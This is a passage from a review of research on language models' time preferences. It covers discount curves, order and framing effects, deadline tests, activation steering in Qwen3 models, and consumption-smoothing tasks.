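Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, got a less encouraging result from a stricter test on some of the same outcomes. They had an AI model write versions of each outcome to make seven in all, from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. GPT-5.4's choices met this standard across all seven versions in 41 percent of cases without reasoning and 59 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54 and 74 percent. These figures aren't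 comparable with those for people, because one small dip counts as a failure here, whereas the screening rules for people allow a rise of up to a fifth of the reward. Still, the results suggest that a larger model isn't necessarily more coherent.

### Does a hyperbola mean caring about the future?

Mazeika and colleagues describe hyperbolic discounting as giving more weight to long-term outcomes. They therefore also infer from the curve's shape that the larger models place "considerable weight on future value".

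The shape of a discount curve doesn't by itself show how patient someone is, because a hyperbola can be arbitrarily steep. In the 1999 heroin study, the human comparison group had a k of 0.013 per day, at which a payoff due in five years keeps 4 percent of its value. The heroin group's k was 0.025, at which the payoff keeps 2 percent. Someone who discounts exponentially at 10 percent a year is far more patient over the same delay, since the payoff keeps 62 percent of its value, about 15 times as much as for the comparison group.

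The inference is partly right. If a hyperbola and an exponential agree at one delay, the hyperbola gives higher values at every longer delay but lower values at every shorter one. Suppose both curves put the value of a payoff due in 60 months, the longest delay in the experiment, at 0.25. At 12 months, the hyperbola gives 0.63 and the exponential 0.76. Over the range of delays in the experiment, the hyperbolic chooser would therefore care less about the future. How much GPT-4o cares about the future depends on the height of its curve, which we can't learn from a good fit to a hyperbola.

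A good fit also doesn't rule out other curves. Mazeika and colleagues compared only exponential and hyperbolic curves, and the early payment was always immediate. Under beta-delta discounting, value drops as soon as a payment is delayed at all, then declines at a constant rate. An exponential curve would fit those choices badly too, and they might look hyperbolic. Delaying both payments would help distinguish beta-delta from hyperbolic discounting.

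### When longer delays need less compensation

*Utility Engineering* shows what an orderly model looks like. *Sparks of Rationality* shows how many models are not orderly. One part of its grid set a later payment of $25, $55 or $85, due in 7 to 180 days, against 14 smaller immediate sums. The other part combined seven pairs of amounts, from $6 or $7 up to $40 or $57, with six pairs of dates between today and six weeks away. The analysis then fitted one equation to each model's choices:

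log-odds of waiting = b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium

The premium is the extra money offered for waiting, as a share of the sooner amount. Anyone who discounts the future should have a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, which means the premium that makes waiting a 50-50 choice rises with the delay, D. For a hyperbolic chooser whose sooner amount is paid today, that premium is kD, a straight line through zero.

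For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the line sloped in the opposite direction from the one expected. The longer the delay, the less extra money it took to make the model wait. Gilroy and colleagues found roughly this pattern in seven of 1,198 people. Most of the other models in *Sparks of Rationality*, including several that reason before answering, also lacked the expected slope.

The grid of delays and sums could be part of the problem. In the part with longer delays, the experimenters cycled through the delays as they went down the list of immediate sums, so each sum seems to have been paired with only one delay. That makes it harder to separate the effect of delay from the effect of money. The part with shorter delays avoids this problem because it used every combination. Present bias probably doesn't explain the reversed slope, because all of the longest delays were compared with money today,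 and present bias would have made those delays less attractive.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value, switching sharply at the point where the gamble became the better bet. Its trouble with delay was therefore not simply an inability to compare numbers. Other models also choose consistently under risk. In Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and their risk. The models almost never chose an investment that was worse on both counts, and their rankings were nearly free of cycles. A likely reason for Qwen3-4B's trouble with delay is that the chooser must supply a discount rate to value a delayed payment, whereas a gamble comes with everything needed to calculate its expected value.

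Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. But turning reasoning on or off changed the size of the premiums, so the model has at least two discount curves. Its choices were also much less orderly when Rios-Sialer and colleagues searched for its switching points.

*Sparks of Rationality* also looked at sadness, which makes people less willing to wait for money. The experimenters induced it either by instructing the model to express sadness or by adding a vector for sadness to its internal activity. Several models still didn't wait more often as the premium per day of delay increased. The tendency to wait more for a higher premium was often weaker in Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 than in the Llama models, and sometimes it wasn't steady. If a model's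 choices don't follow an orderly curve to begin with, a change in how often it waits may not be a change in patience.

Even a larger model, Qwen3-32B, sometimes became less likely to choose the later payment as that payment grew. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) averaged the model's answers over all the amounts partly for this reason.

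### Does order matter if the model is indifferent?

Many models choose a different option when the two options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is often harmless, because always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say so. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the money to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. Averaging over both orders, which treats order-dependent answers as indifference, also made the fitted preferences better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

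Buchanan and Foster's findings are compatible with this. Moving an investment to a different place in the list changed the value a model assigned to it, but affected the model's choice mainly when the options were already close in value.

An order effect counts against a stable discount rate only if it persists when one option is clearly better. We can check this for two of the Claude models in the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, using prompts that set no deadline and offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. The larger sum was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000, with 16 prompts for each amount in each order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum in about 8 of the 48 prompts that listed it first and about 45 of the 48 that listed it second. Even at $500,000, then, it chose the ten-year sum in at most about 8 of 16 prompts when that sum came first and at least about 13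 of 16 when it came second. The same limits apply to the other two amounts, so the order affected its choices at all three. The same arithmetic gives a similar result for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A chooser with a discount rate is indifferent at one amount, or within a narrow range around it. Sonnet appears indifferent from $100,000 to $500,000, which corresponds to discount rates from about 18 to 40 percent a year, too wide a range to count as a single rate.

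### A deadline that only one payment can meet

When the same experiment sets a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the right choice however patient the chooser is.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 prompts. The prompts covered every combination of the three later sums, ten deadline conditions (no deadline, and nine deadlines from one month to 50 years), eight descriptions of the situation, two styles of label and both orders. The table shows the share of prompts in which each of four models chose the ten-year sum.

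| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without reasoning first, nearly always took whichever option came first. Its 47 to 53 percent reflects this habit rather than guessing, since a model that guessed would give the same answer to about half of the swapped pairs, and this one did so in 0 to 6 percent. Indifference can't explain the habit either, because raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. The model was perfectly stable, however, when the deadline was six months or ten years,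 the two dates that appear in the options. It may have been matching dates without working out what could arrive in time.

The original Qwen3-4B made a different mistake. The longer the deadline, the more often it chose the ten-year sum, even though that sum would still arrive too late. Longer deadlines seem to have made it favor later payoffs in general. Because its answers changed smoothly with the deadline, a researcher who checked only for a smooth trend could mistake this for sensible behavior.

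The leading commercial models did much better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the payment that could arrive in time in 95 to 100 percent of cases. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer did so in fewer than 50 percent. Most models did better when the prompt described a committee's decision or emphasized trade-offs, and worse when it described a personal choice.

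Rios-Sialer and colleagues think that the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early payment", rather than by working out which payments could arrive by the deadline. They cite a jump in how often the models chose the ten-year sum, from at most 3 percent of the time at every deadline under ten years to 99 percent at ten years. But correct reasoning would produce a similar jump, because the later payment always took ten years and the experiment tested no deadline between five and ten. A better test would move the later payment to three years and keep a five-year deadline. A model following the crude rule would still take the early payment, even though the later one would arrive in time.

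The results at longer deadlines are more informative. Both payments arrive in time whether the deadline is 10, 20 or 50 years. Haiku and Sonnet firmly chose the later payment at ten years, but at 20 and 50 years they went back to choosing by position, as they did with no deadline. This fits a habit of matching the deadline to a date in the options. The evidence for such a habit is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave the same answer in 98 percent of swapped pairs at both 20 and 50 years. For GPT-5.4, that share fell to 73 percent at 50 years.

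### Which models have a discount rate?

The evidence for a stable discount curve is strongest for GPT-4o, at least for sums of $1,000 and up over periods of up to five years. In earlier studies, GPT-4 also responded to both money and delay, but its discount rate depended on the task and was much lower for dollars than for tokens. Qwen3-8B's behavior also varied by task, with orderly choices on one grid but not in another study.

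Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 may well have discount curves. They chose the later payment more often when it was larger, gave the same answer in 92 percent of swapped pairs when there was no deadline, and almost never missed a deadline that mattered. But the early payment always came in six months and the later one in ten years, so we don't know how their choices change with delay. Their answers give only a rough upper limit on their discount rates.

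A discount rate can be computed from the answers of GPT-3.5, Qwen3-4B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the evidence doesn't show that their choices follow a stable discount curve. Qwen3-4B scored k = 0.0025 on a questionnaire, but on the grid in *Sparks of Rationality*, with reasoning on, it needed less money to wait longer. The score of 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini is also doubtful as a discount rate, because a chooser who ignored the dates could get the same score.

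## Can prompting, steering or training change a model's time preference?

A settled discount rate should be fairly hard to change. If a few words in a prompt can make a patient model impatient, we learn less about the model from a rate measured without those words. Researchers have tried to shift models' choices between present and future payoffs by rewording the prompt, adding a steering vector to the model's internal activity, and controlling what the model learns in training. Prompts and steering vectors change some models' choices, sometimes by a lot. Very few researchers have tried to train a language model to be more or less patient.

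### Telling a model to be patient

Other studies had already shifted models' answers by changing the language, persona or reasoning, but the simplest approach is to tell the model how patient to be. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Ali Mazyaki and three colleagues gave 12 models from six companies a list of eight choices adapted from experiments on people. The early payment came in one week and fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The model had to reply with only the number of the first question where it would rather wait. A model that replied "7" would take 15 cents early but would wait for the 20 cents if the early payment were 14, so its discount factor for the extra three weeks is between 0.70 and 0.75.

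Mazyaki and colleagues tested models under 12 instructions, including one to be future-oriented in all later answers and another to be present-oriented. They define a model's Manipulability of Time Orientation as its average discount factor under the future-oriented instruction minus its average under the present-oriented one. Their discount factors range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the measure can't exceed 0.33.

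DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok 3 mini came close to that maximum, but the other ten models did not. Of those ten, Grok 3 and Gemma 3 gave the same number in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave widely scattered numbers. GPT-4o was even less patient on average when told to be future-oriented.

Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o misunderstood the instruction, but it may instead have misunderstood the reply format. A more patient chooser starts waiting earlier in the list, and so gives a lower number. A model that has to reply immediately with only a number could easily link "future-oriented" with a higher one. The two models that succeeded both reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out that a lower number means more patience. Asking the eight questions separately would show whether the other models can follow the instruction when they don't have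 to convert it into a position on a list.

The scale also has a low ceiling. Anyone who gives up 19 cents in one week for 20 cents in four weeks gets the top score of 0.95. Compounded over a year, that factor leaves a payoff with 41 percent of its value, a discount rate of about 144 percent. A model that discounts at 5 percent a year would get the same score as one that discounts at 140 percent. The measure can therefore show that a model becomes less patient when asked to, but not how patient it can become.

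The two responsive models were more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a national disaster. No model responded to being told it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe. When told to act as an AI, the two responsive models were fairly patient, and Mazyaki and colleagues take this to mean that the models had adopted a future orientation as their own. But texts often portray AI systems as calm and calculating, so the models may have been playing a familiar role, as they did with the finance minister. The study also compared the models with a group of people but doesn't give the group's size.

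Mazyaki and colleagues then asked the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek's model had answered "7", which it attributed to "a model of common human decision-making" and not to any preference of its own. On another attempt it had answered "5", which implies a discount factor of 0.80 to 0.85, and it attributed the difference to having no stable internal state. Qwen's model moved from 5 to 4 and gave a similar explanation. Gemini's model first described its switch at question 6 as a personal valuation, then as an example of how a typical person might answer.

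DeepSeek's model also described a calculation in which people start to wait when the later sum is about 30 percent larger. But 20 cents is 43 percent more than 14, so the model probably didn't reach its answer that way. The change from 7 to 5 is better evidence because it shows directly that the same question produced different discount rates.

### Changes in wording that shouldn't matter

A framing effect is a change in a model's answer caused by a change in wording or presentation that, unlike an instruction to be patient, adds no good reason to choose differently. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* tested four such effects already found in people.

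The magnitude effect is the greater patience with larger sums mentioned earlier. Someone might take $50 now over $80 in 60 days, but wait 60 days for $8,000 instead of taking $5,000 now. The sign effect is that people discount gains more steeply than losses. The same person might demand $80 in 60 days for giving up $50 today, yet refuse to pay more than $60 in 60 days to put off a $50 bill. In *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers*, four of the 16 studies found the magnitude effect and one found the sign effect.

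The hidden-zero effect is people's tendency to choose the later payment more often when each option also states the date on which it pays $0. For example, "$50 today or $80 in 60 days" becomes "$50 today and $0 in 60 days, or $0 today and $80 in 60 days", with the payments unchanged. The decimal effect is a change in people's patience when the amounts include cents, such as $50.25 instead of $50.

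The language models showed the magnitude, sign and hidden-zero effects, but not the decimal effect. They also discounted exponentially, whereas people usually discount hyperbolically. According to the study, these two differences from people suggest that the models were not simply repeating published findings about human choice.

That inference is reasonable but not strong. The decimal effect is much less well known than the magnitude effect, so a model that learned about human choice from its training text could easily reproduce only the magnitude effect. Exponential discounting is the standard formula in finance textbooks, so a model could have learned it from text too. The exponential result conflicts with the hyperbolic curve that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, but differences in models, amounts or delays could explain this.

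The study also proposes a cause for the framing effects. Language models represent words and numbers as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. In these embeddings, large sums of money were closer to words about delay and the future than small sums were. This makes sense, since people often write about large sums in connection with mortgages, pensions and long-term plans. When a sum is large, this association may lead the model to favour the later payment without weighing the delay at all.

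So far this is only a correlation. Models may represent large sums close to words about the future, and may be more patient with large sums, without the first causing the second. A stronger test would change how close a sum is to those words inside the model and see whether the model's choices also change.

Human patience is also easy to shift. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes studies in which emotional cues, or drawing more attention to the amount or the delay, changed people's discounting. The effect of delay in particular is "fragile" and changes with superficial features of the situation. Framing effects alone therefore don't show that a model is less stable than people.

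### Finding time preference inside Qwen3-4B

Steering changes a model's internal activity without changing the prompt. To do this well, a researcher needs to know where in the network the relevant information is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for it in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that mostly chose by position when it faced a deadline.

The model passes text through 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. It keeps a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately.

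Rios-Sialer and colleagues started with probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is about the short term or the long term. They used 500 pairs of answers that mentioned time openly and 500 that only implied it. The best probe used activity from layer 26 and was right 99.2 percent of the time. The information is therefore present at that layer, but the model might not use it when it chooses.

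They then estimated how much each component influenced the answer. One method uses gradients to approximate how much the answer would change if a component's activity changed slightly. It needs little enough computation to apply to the whole network, and it pointed mainly to layer 24, with a second group of important components in layers 31 to 35.

Activation patching is slower but gives direct causal evidence. The researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in their time horizon, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and check whether the choice changes. Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention component in layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by the feed-forward components in layers 35 and 31 and the attention component in layer 21.

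All of these methods identified layers 17 to 35. That is more than half of the network, so the finding that a few components matter most is more informative than the range itself. These layers also aren't specific to time preference. The attention component in layer 24 was also important when the model only had to classify a goal as short-term or long-term, and a probe on layers 19 to 31 predicted how reliable a chain of reasoning was, which is unrelated to time, with over 95 percent accuracy.

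Inside this region, time horizons from seconds to centuries lay in order along a curve. At the markers between the user's message and the model's reply, the prompts instead formed two separate groups, depending on whether the model went on to choose the early or the late option. The model therefore seems to have largely settled on an option before it wrote its first word.

#### Adding a vector

Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the model with the vector that their probe had used to separate long-term from short-term answers. They multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activity at one layer as it ran. A positive strength should favor long-term answers and a negative one short-term answers.

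Steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised the odds of the long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4 (the underlying score rose from 0.17 to 1.39, and e^1.22 ≈ 3.4). If we read the score as ordinary log-odds, the chance of a long-term answer rose from about 54 to 80 percent. When the model wrote freely, positive steering made its answers sound more strategic, and negative steering made them sound more like responses to an emergency.

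Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate. A likely reason is that a vector added at layer 26 comes too late to influence the important attention component in layer 24. A researcher who steered at the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore have underestimated how well steering can work.

Steering worked best at a strength of 50, but at 60 the model's writing got worse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that adding a straight vector eventually pushes the model's internal activity off the curve that represents time. They call their steering evidence suggestive. It comes from choices between written answers, such as a short-term and a long-term plan, so it doesn't give a discount rate for money.

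### Steering choices about money

Mráz and Shenk tested whether a vector made from written answers also changes choices about money. They used Qwen3-32B, a model about eight times the size, with reasoning turned off. To make the vector, they used 400 questions, each with one long-term and one short-term answer. For a question about planning a project, for instance, one answer was about what the team could deliver in 30 days and the other about where it wanted to be in 10 years. They averaged the model's internal activity over the long-term answers and subtracted its average over the short-term answers.

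Posing as a user seeking advice, they then asked the model whether to take one sum now or another later. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. For each delay, they estimated the multiple at which the model began to recommend waiting. The table shows this multiple, averaged over all delays, for steering at layer 40.

| Steering | Multiple needed to wait | Share of answers that recommended waiting |
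|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

Without steering, the model needed about $267 later to give up $100 now. Short-term steering raised this to $834, and long-term steering lowered it to $112. The gap was widest at a delay of ten years. With short-term steering, the model took the immediate money even when the later sum was 100 times as large. With long-term steering, it would wait ten years for less than 1.8 times the immediate sum, a return of about 6 percent a year.

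These changes are large, but so were the vectors. At full strength, the added vector was about a third to two-thirds the size of the model's normal activity at that point. Any disturbance that big might change the answers, so Mráz and Shenk also tested random vectors of the same size. With the real vector, the multiple under negative steering was 4.6 to 14.5 times the multiple under positive steering, depending on the layer. With random vectors, this ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so some had the opposite effect. The result therefore depends on the vector's direction and not only on its size.

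It is less clear what the direction represents. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, while short-term answers tend to be more practical and urgent. In a test question about a failed system, for example, the short-term answer is to contain the damage and the long-term answer is to redesign the system to prevent another failure. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may partly encode this difference in style. The vector's effect on choices about money suggests that it also captures something about time preference, but a model steered toward the style of a strategic adviser might recommend waiting because of the style alone.

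They also tried the vector on TravelPlanner, a test in which a model plans a multi-day trip within a budget. Moderate steering towards the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Steering towards the short term reduced it, and so did the strongest long-term steering, even though that strength had produced the most patient choices about money.

#### When a vector for risk changes patience

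Steering a model with a vector for one preference can also change another. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen studied several models' choices about risk, time and sharing money. They trained a linear probe using prompts that drew out cautious or daring answers, and found a single direction, a "risk axis", that correctly ordered the models' choices between lotteries. They then steered the models along this axis and measured all three kinds of choice.

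Pushing a model towards risk-taking lowered its discount rate, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. How much models shared changed only slightly, in ways that differed between models. Leng and Nguyen conclude that the models represent risk and time preference along a common dimension but keep social preferences largely separate.

More cautious people tend to be more patient, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. The models' pattern makes sense if they treat a delayed payment as one that might never arrive. A cautious chooser would then take the certain $50 today, and a daring one would wait for the $80. Leng and Nguyen's vector may therefore have changed how the models treated the risk of waiting, rather than their time preference in the strict sense.

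An experiment could test this by telling the model that both payments are guaranteed. If the risk vector then stopped affecting patience, the doubt about payment would explain the link. If it still had the same effect, the case for a shared dimension would be stronger.

#### Is steering better than a prompt?

Neither Mráz and Shenk nor Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared their vectors with a prompt that asks for long-term thinking. Evidence from other behaviors is mixed. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced the steering method both studies use, found that for most behaviors it tested, a vector could move the model further than a system prompt alone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, reviewing later work, note that prompting still does better than steering on many benchmarks.

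Steering vectors also fail fairly often, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) investigates why. One of its test behaviors is choosing smaller immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. It produces examples of this behavior by telling the model to answer as someone who wants immediate gratification, and produces contrasting examples with opposite instructions. A vector built from such examples may represent playing an impatient person as much as impatience itself.

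Steering also may not carry over to longer tasks. Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), found that they could steer models' economic preferences more effectively in simple settings than in complex, changing ones. A steering vector that changes a model's answer to a question about $100 may have less effect on an agent that makes hundreds of decisions.

### What a model trained only on arithmetic can tell us

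Training could change a model's time preference more permanently than a prompt or a steering vector. In the best-known experiment on this subject, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) studied where human-like discounting comes from. For *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, they built a model with about 10 million parameters and trained it on a million equations. The model saw no ordinary text, so it couldn't have learned about human impatience by reading about it.

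The equations were the kind needed to value uncertain or delayed payments, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. In one version of the training data, small amounts were much more common than large ones, as in real bank transactions, and in another, all amounts were equally common.

Zhu and colleagues wrote each choice from two earlier human experiments as a calculation, gave it to this model, which they call Arithmetic-GPT, and recorded the model's internal activity. They then fitted a regression that used this activity to predict how often people had chosen each option. They did not ask the model itself to choose between payments. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained.

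| Basis of the prediction | Experiment with 221 people | Experiment with 12,906 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic amounts | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, all amounts equally common | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic amounts, but random signs and no answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 53.4% | 36.1% |
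| Llama 3 70B, internal activity | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Arithmetic-GPT did better than the hyperbola in both experiments. The comparison favors Arithmetic-GPT, because the regression used hundreds of numbers from the model, while the hyperbola has only k to adjust. But a regression on just as many numbers from the untrained model did far worse, so the training helped.

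Much of that contribution didn't depend on correct arithmetic. When Zhu and colleagues removed the answers from the training equations and made the signs random, the model still explained 60.7 and 80.1 percent of the variation. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from seeing how numbers look and how often they occur. Using realistic amounts also made little difference for choices over time.

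Realistic amounts did matter for one result, the trained model's representation of discount factors, which Zhu and colleagues examined for delays of 0 to 30 periods. In the version with realistic amounts, the representations followed a curve close to a hyperbola with k = 0.08, within the range found in people, and later dates were closer together than earlier ones. The other versions and Llama 3 showed less of this pattern.

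Zhu and colleagues suggest that human-like discounting could therefore come from learning to calculate approximately with numbers from everyday life, without language. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) make the related argument that hyperbolic discounting in people reflects mistakes they make because delayed payoffs are hard to value. They found that people whose discounting is more hyperbolic also tend to choose less consistently.

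This would explain the shape of the discount curve better than it explains impatience. Zhu and colleagues supplied the discounting themselves, using a factor of 0.85 a year for every choice, so the model didn't have to learn that later money is worth less. They also give 0.99 as the matching daily factor, but 0.99 a day compounds to less than 0.03 over a year. If they used it in the calculations, a delay given in days would have reduced a payoff's value far more than the same delay given in years, which could itself produce a human-like pattern.

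The explanation also fits poorly with the results from larger models. If mistakes in calculation caused hyperbolic discounting, better models should discount more exponentially. But Mazeika and colleagues found that, among models with a consistent curve, the more capable ones were more hyperbolic, even though they can calculate compound interest well. These models may have learned hyperbolic discounting from text by or about people, which Zhu and colleagues excluded from their experiment.

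In the two rows for Llama 3, the model's internal activity predicted people's choices about as well as Arithmetic-GPT's did, but its own choices explained only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in what people chose. A model can therefore contain the information needed to predict people's choices and still choose differently.

### Has anyone trained a model to be patient?

No published study seems to have trained a language model specifically to change its time preference and then measured the result. The closest work is about risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) tries to match models to individual users' risk preferences, for instance those of a user who avoids risk when there is something to gain but takes risks to avoid a loss. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to make agents less greedy in step-by-step tasks, but a greedy agent may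 just explore too little, so this doesn't directly test time preference.

A similar experiment for time preference would not be hard to design. A researcher could generate thousands of choices between early and late payments, label each with the choice someone with a k of 0.001 would make, and train a model on them. It would then be worth testing the model on other tasks. If it also became more patient with non-monetary rewards or when running a simulated shop, the training would have changed something more general than its answers to one kind of question.

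Developers have probably changed models' patience through ordinary training without meaning to. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to be a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that this stage makes models harder to shift with information in the prompt, as measured on several scales of values, including one for long-term and short-term orientation. One end of that scale puts future rewards first, and the other puts tradition, present obligations and immediate benefits first. A person can care about both tradition and the distant future, so the scale doesn't measure time preference in the sense used for money. But the general result might explain why some models in the study by Mazyaki and colleagues didn't respond to instructions about time.

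### Does a changeable preference count as one?

A model that becomes patient or impatient on request may have no time preference of its own, or it may have one but follow the instruction instead.

The best argument that a language model has no time preference of its own is that it never answers without a context. If we ask a person to pretend to be impatient, we can still find out what they really prefer, because at some point they stop pretending and have to live with their choices. Removing the instruction from a model only gives it a different prompt to answer. The models that gave Mazyaki and colleagues different answers on different attempts don't seem to have had a fixed answer to return to. On this view, a discount rate belongs to a model and a prompt together, and the model has no true rate apart from the prompt.

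The best argument on the other side is that following an instruction is a skill. A financial adviser can recommend spending to one client and saving to another and still easily decide about their own pension. Likewise, the failure of Grok 3 and Gemma 3 to respond to an instruction doesn't show that they have firm preferences, since they may not have understood what to do. Emotion, attention and wording also easily shift human discounting, yet few people conclude that humans have no time preference.

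Steering results don't settle whether a model has a real time preference. A steering vector can change choices in an orderly way while a random vector of the same size can't, which suggests that the model has some internal quantity related to time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that interventions on the human brain can also change people's choices between early and late rewards. But a model needs such a quantity even to play a patient or an impatient character. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a prompt works like steering that adds a different amount at each word. If that is right, prompting and steering may be changing the same thing, so steering can't be relied on to reveal a preference independent of the instructions.

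How easily a preference changes is therefore a poor test of whether it exists. A better test is whether the model keeps making the same choices when nobody asks it to change them. GPT-4o had a smooth discount curve in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, but its answers to Mazyaki and colleagues' list were scattered. The list may have confused the model, or the curve may apply only to the kind of question used to measure it.

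*EconEvals* (2025) has a design that could separate the two interpretations. It asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and estimates the interest rate that best fits the choices. In another version, the prompt gives the interest rate the user wants the model to apply, so each question has a right answer. At 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, the model should wait a year for $111 but not for $110. If a model applied any given rate correctly, but kept to the same rate of its own across many wordings when given none, that would be good evidence of a preference that instructions can override. If its own rate changed with every new wording, its accuracy with the given rates would show only that it can do the calculation.

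## How do models spread saving, spending and job search over time?

Most decisions about present and future payoffs are a matter of degree, unlike a choice between $50 now and $80 later. A worker decides how much of this year's pay to save for retirement, and a job seeker decides how good an offer to hold out for. Researchers have given language models such problems and calculated the discount factor that would make the model's whole plan the best one.

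### What a spending plan reveals

Economists expect people to smooth their consumption, which means keeping spending steadier than income by saving in good years and drawing on savings in bad ones. Smoothing pays because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who is spending little. If u(c) is the satisfaction from spending c in one period, its slope u′(c), called marginal utility, is the gain from one more dollar, and it shrinks as c grows. In the best plan, spending in neighboring periods satisfies the Euler equation:

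u′(c₁) = β(1 + r) × u′(c₂)

The left side is what a person loses by spending one dollar less now. The right side is what they gain by spending that dollar, plus interest at rate r, one period later. If the two sides differ, they can do better by moving a dollar from one period to the other. Here β is the ordinary one-period discount factor, which the beta-delta model calls δ, and does not measure present bias.

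Suppose someone earns $60,000 this year and $20,000 next year, can save at zero interest, and has utility u(c) = ln c, so u′(c) = 1/c. With β = 1, the best plan is to spend $40,000 each year. With β = 0.6, the best plan is to spend $50,000 this year and $30,000 next year, because 1/50,000 = 0.6 × 1/30,000. Even this impatient person saves $10,000, so saving alone isn't evidence of patience.

Working backwards from a plan to β also requires knowing how fast marginal utility falls. A common assumption is u′(c) = c^(−σ), where σ is called risk aversion and a higher σ makes uneven spending more costly. The Euler equation then becomes

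c₂/c₁ = (β(1 + r))^(1/σ)

Logarithmic utility is the case σ = 1, where the plan of $50,000 and $30,000 implies a β of 0.6. If σ is 2, the same plan implies a β of 0.36.

### Dividing money between today and next month

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between a payment today and one in a month. A point was worth a different amount at each date, and the rates changed at random over 25 rounds, which they ran 100 times. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and split them at random between this version of the task and two others.

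The main measure was consistency. A chooser is inconsistent if they pick plan A in a round where they could afford plan B, and pick B in another where A would have cost less, because no fixed preference can explain both choices. The consistency score reflects how far every budget would have to shrink for such contradictions to disappear. A chooser with no contradictions scores 1, and one whose contradictions disappear when budgets shrink by 5 percent scores 0.95. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 and people averaged 0.985. The test could detect careless answers, since 99.9 percent of simulated choosers who divided their points at random contradicted themselves.

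GPT-3.5 also looked slightly more patient than people. In a utility function fitted to the choices, today's payment had 50.4 percent of the weight for GPT-3.5 and 51.3 percent for people. These weights correspond to one-month discount factors of about 0.98 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for people.

But GPT-3.5's figure may have little to do with time. Chen and colleagues ran the same task with three other pairs: two outcomes of a gamble, money for oneself and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. In all four versions, GPT-3.5 put between 50.1 and 51.2 percent of the weight on the favored item, and the curvature of its utility hardly changed. People's weights ranged from 51.3 to 73.5 percent. GPT-3.5 was apparently using one rule to divide points between any two things, which could make its choices consistent even if it had no time preference.

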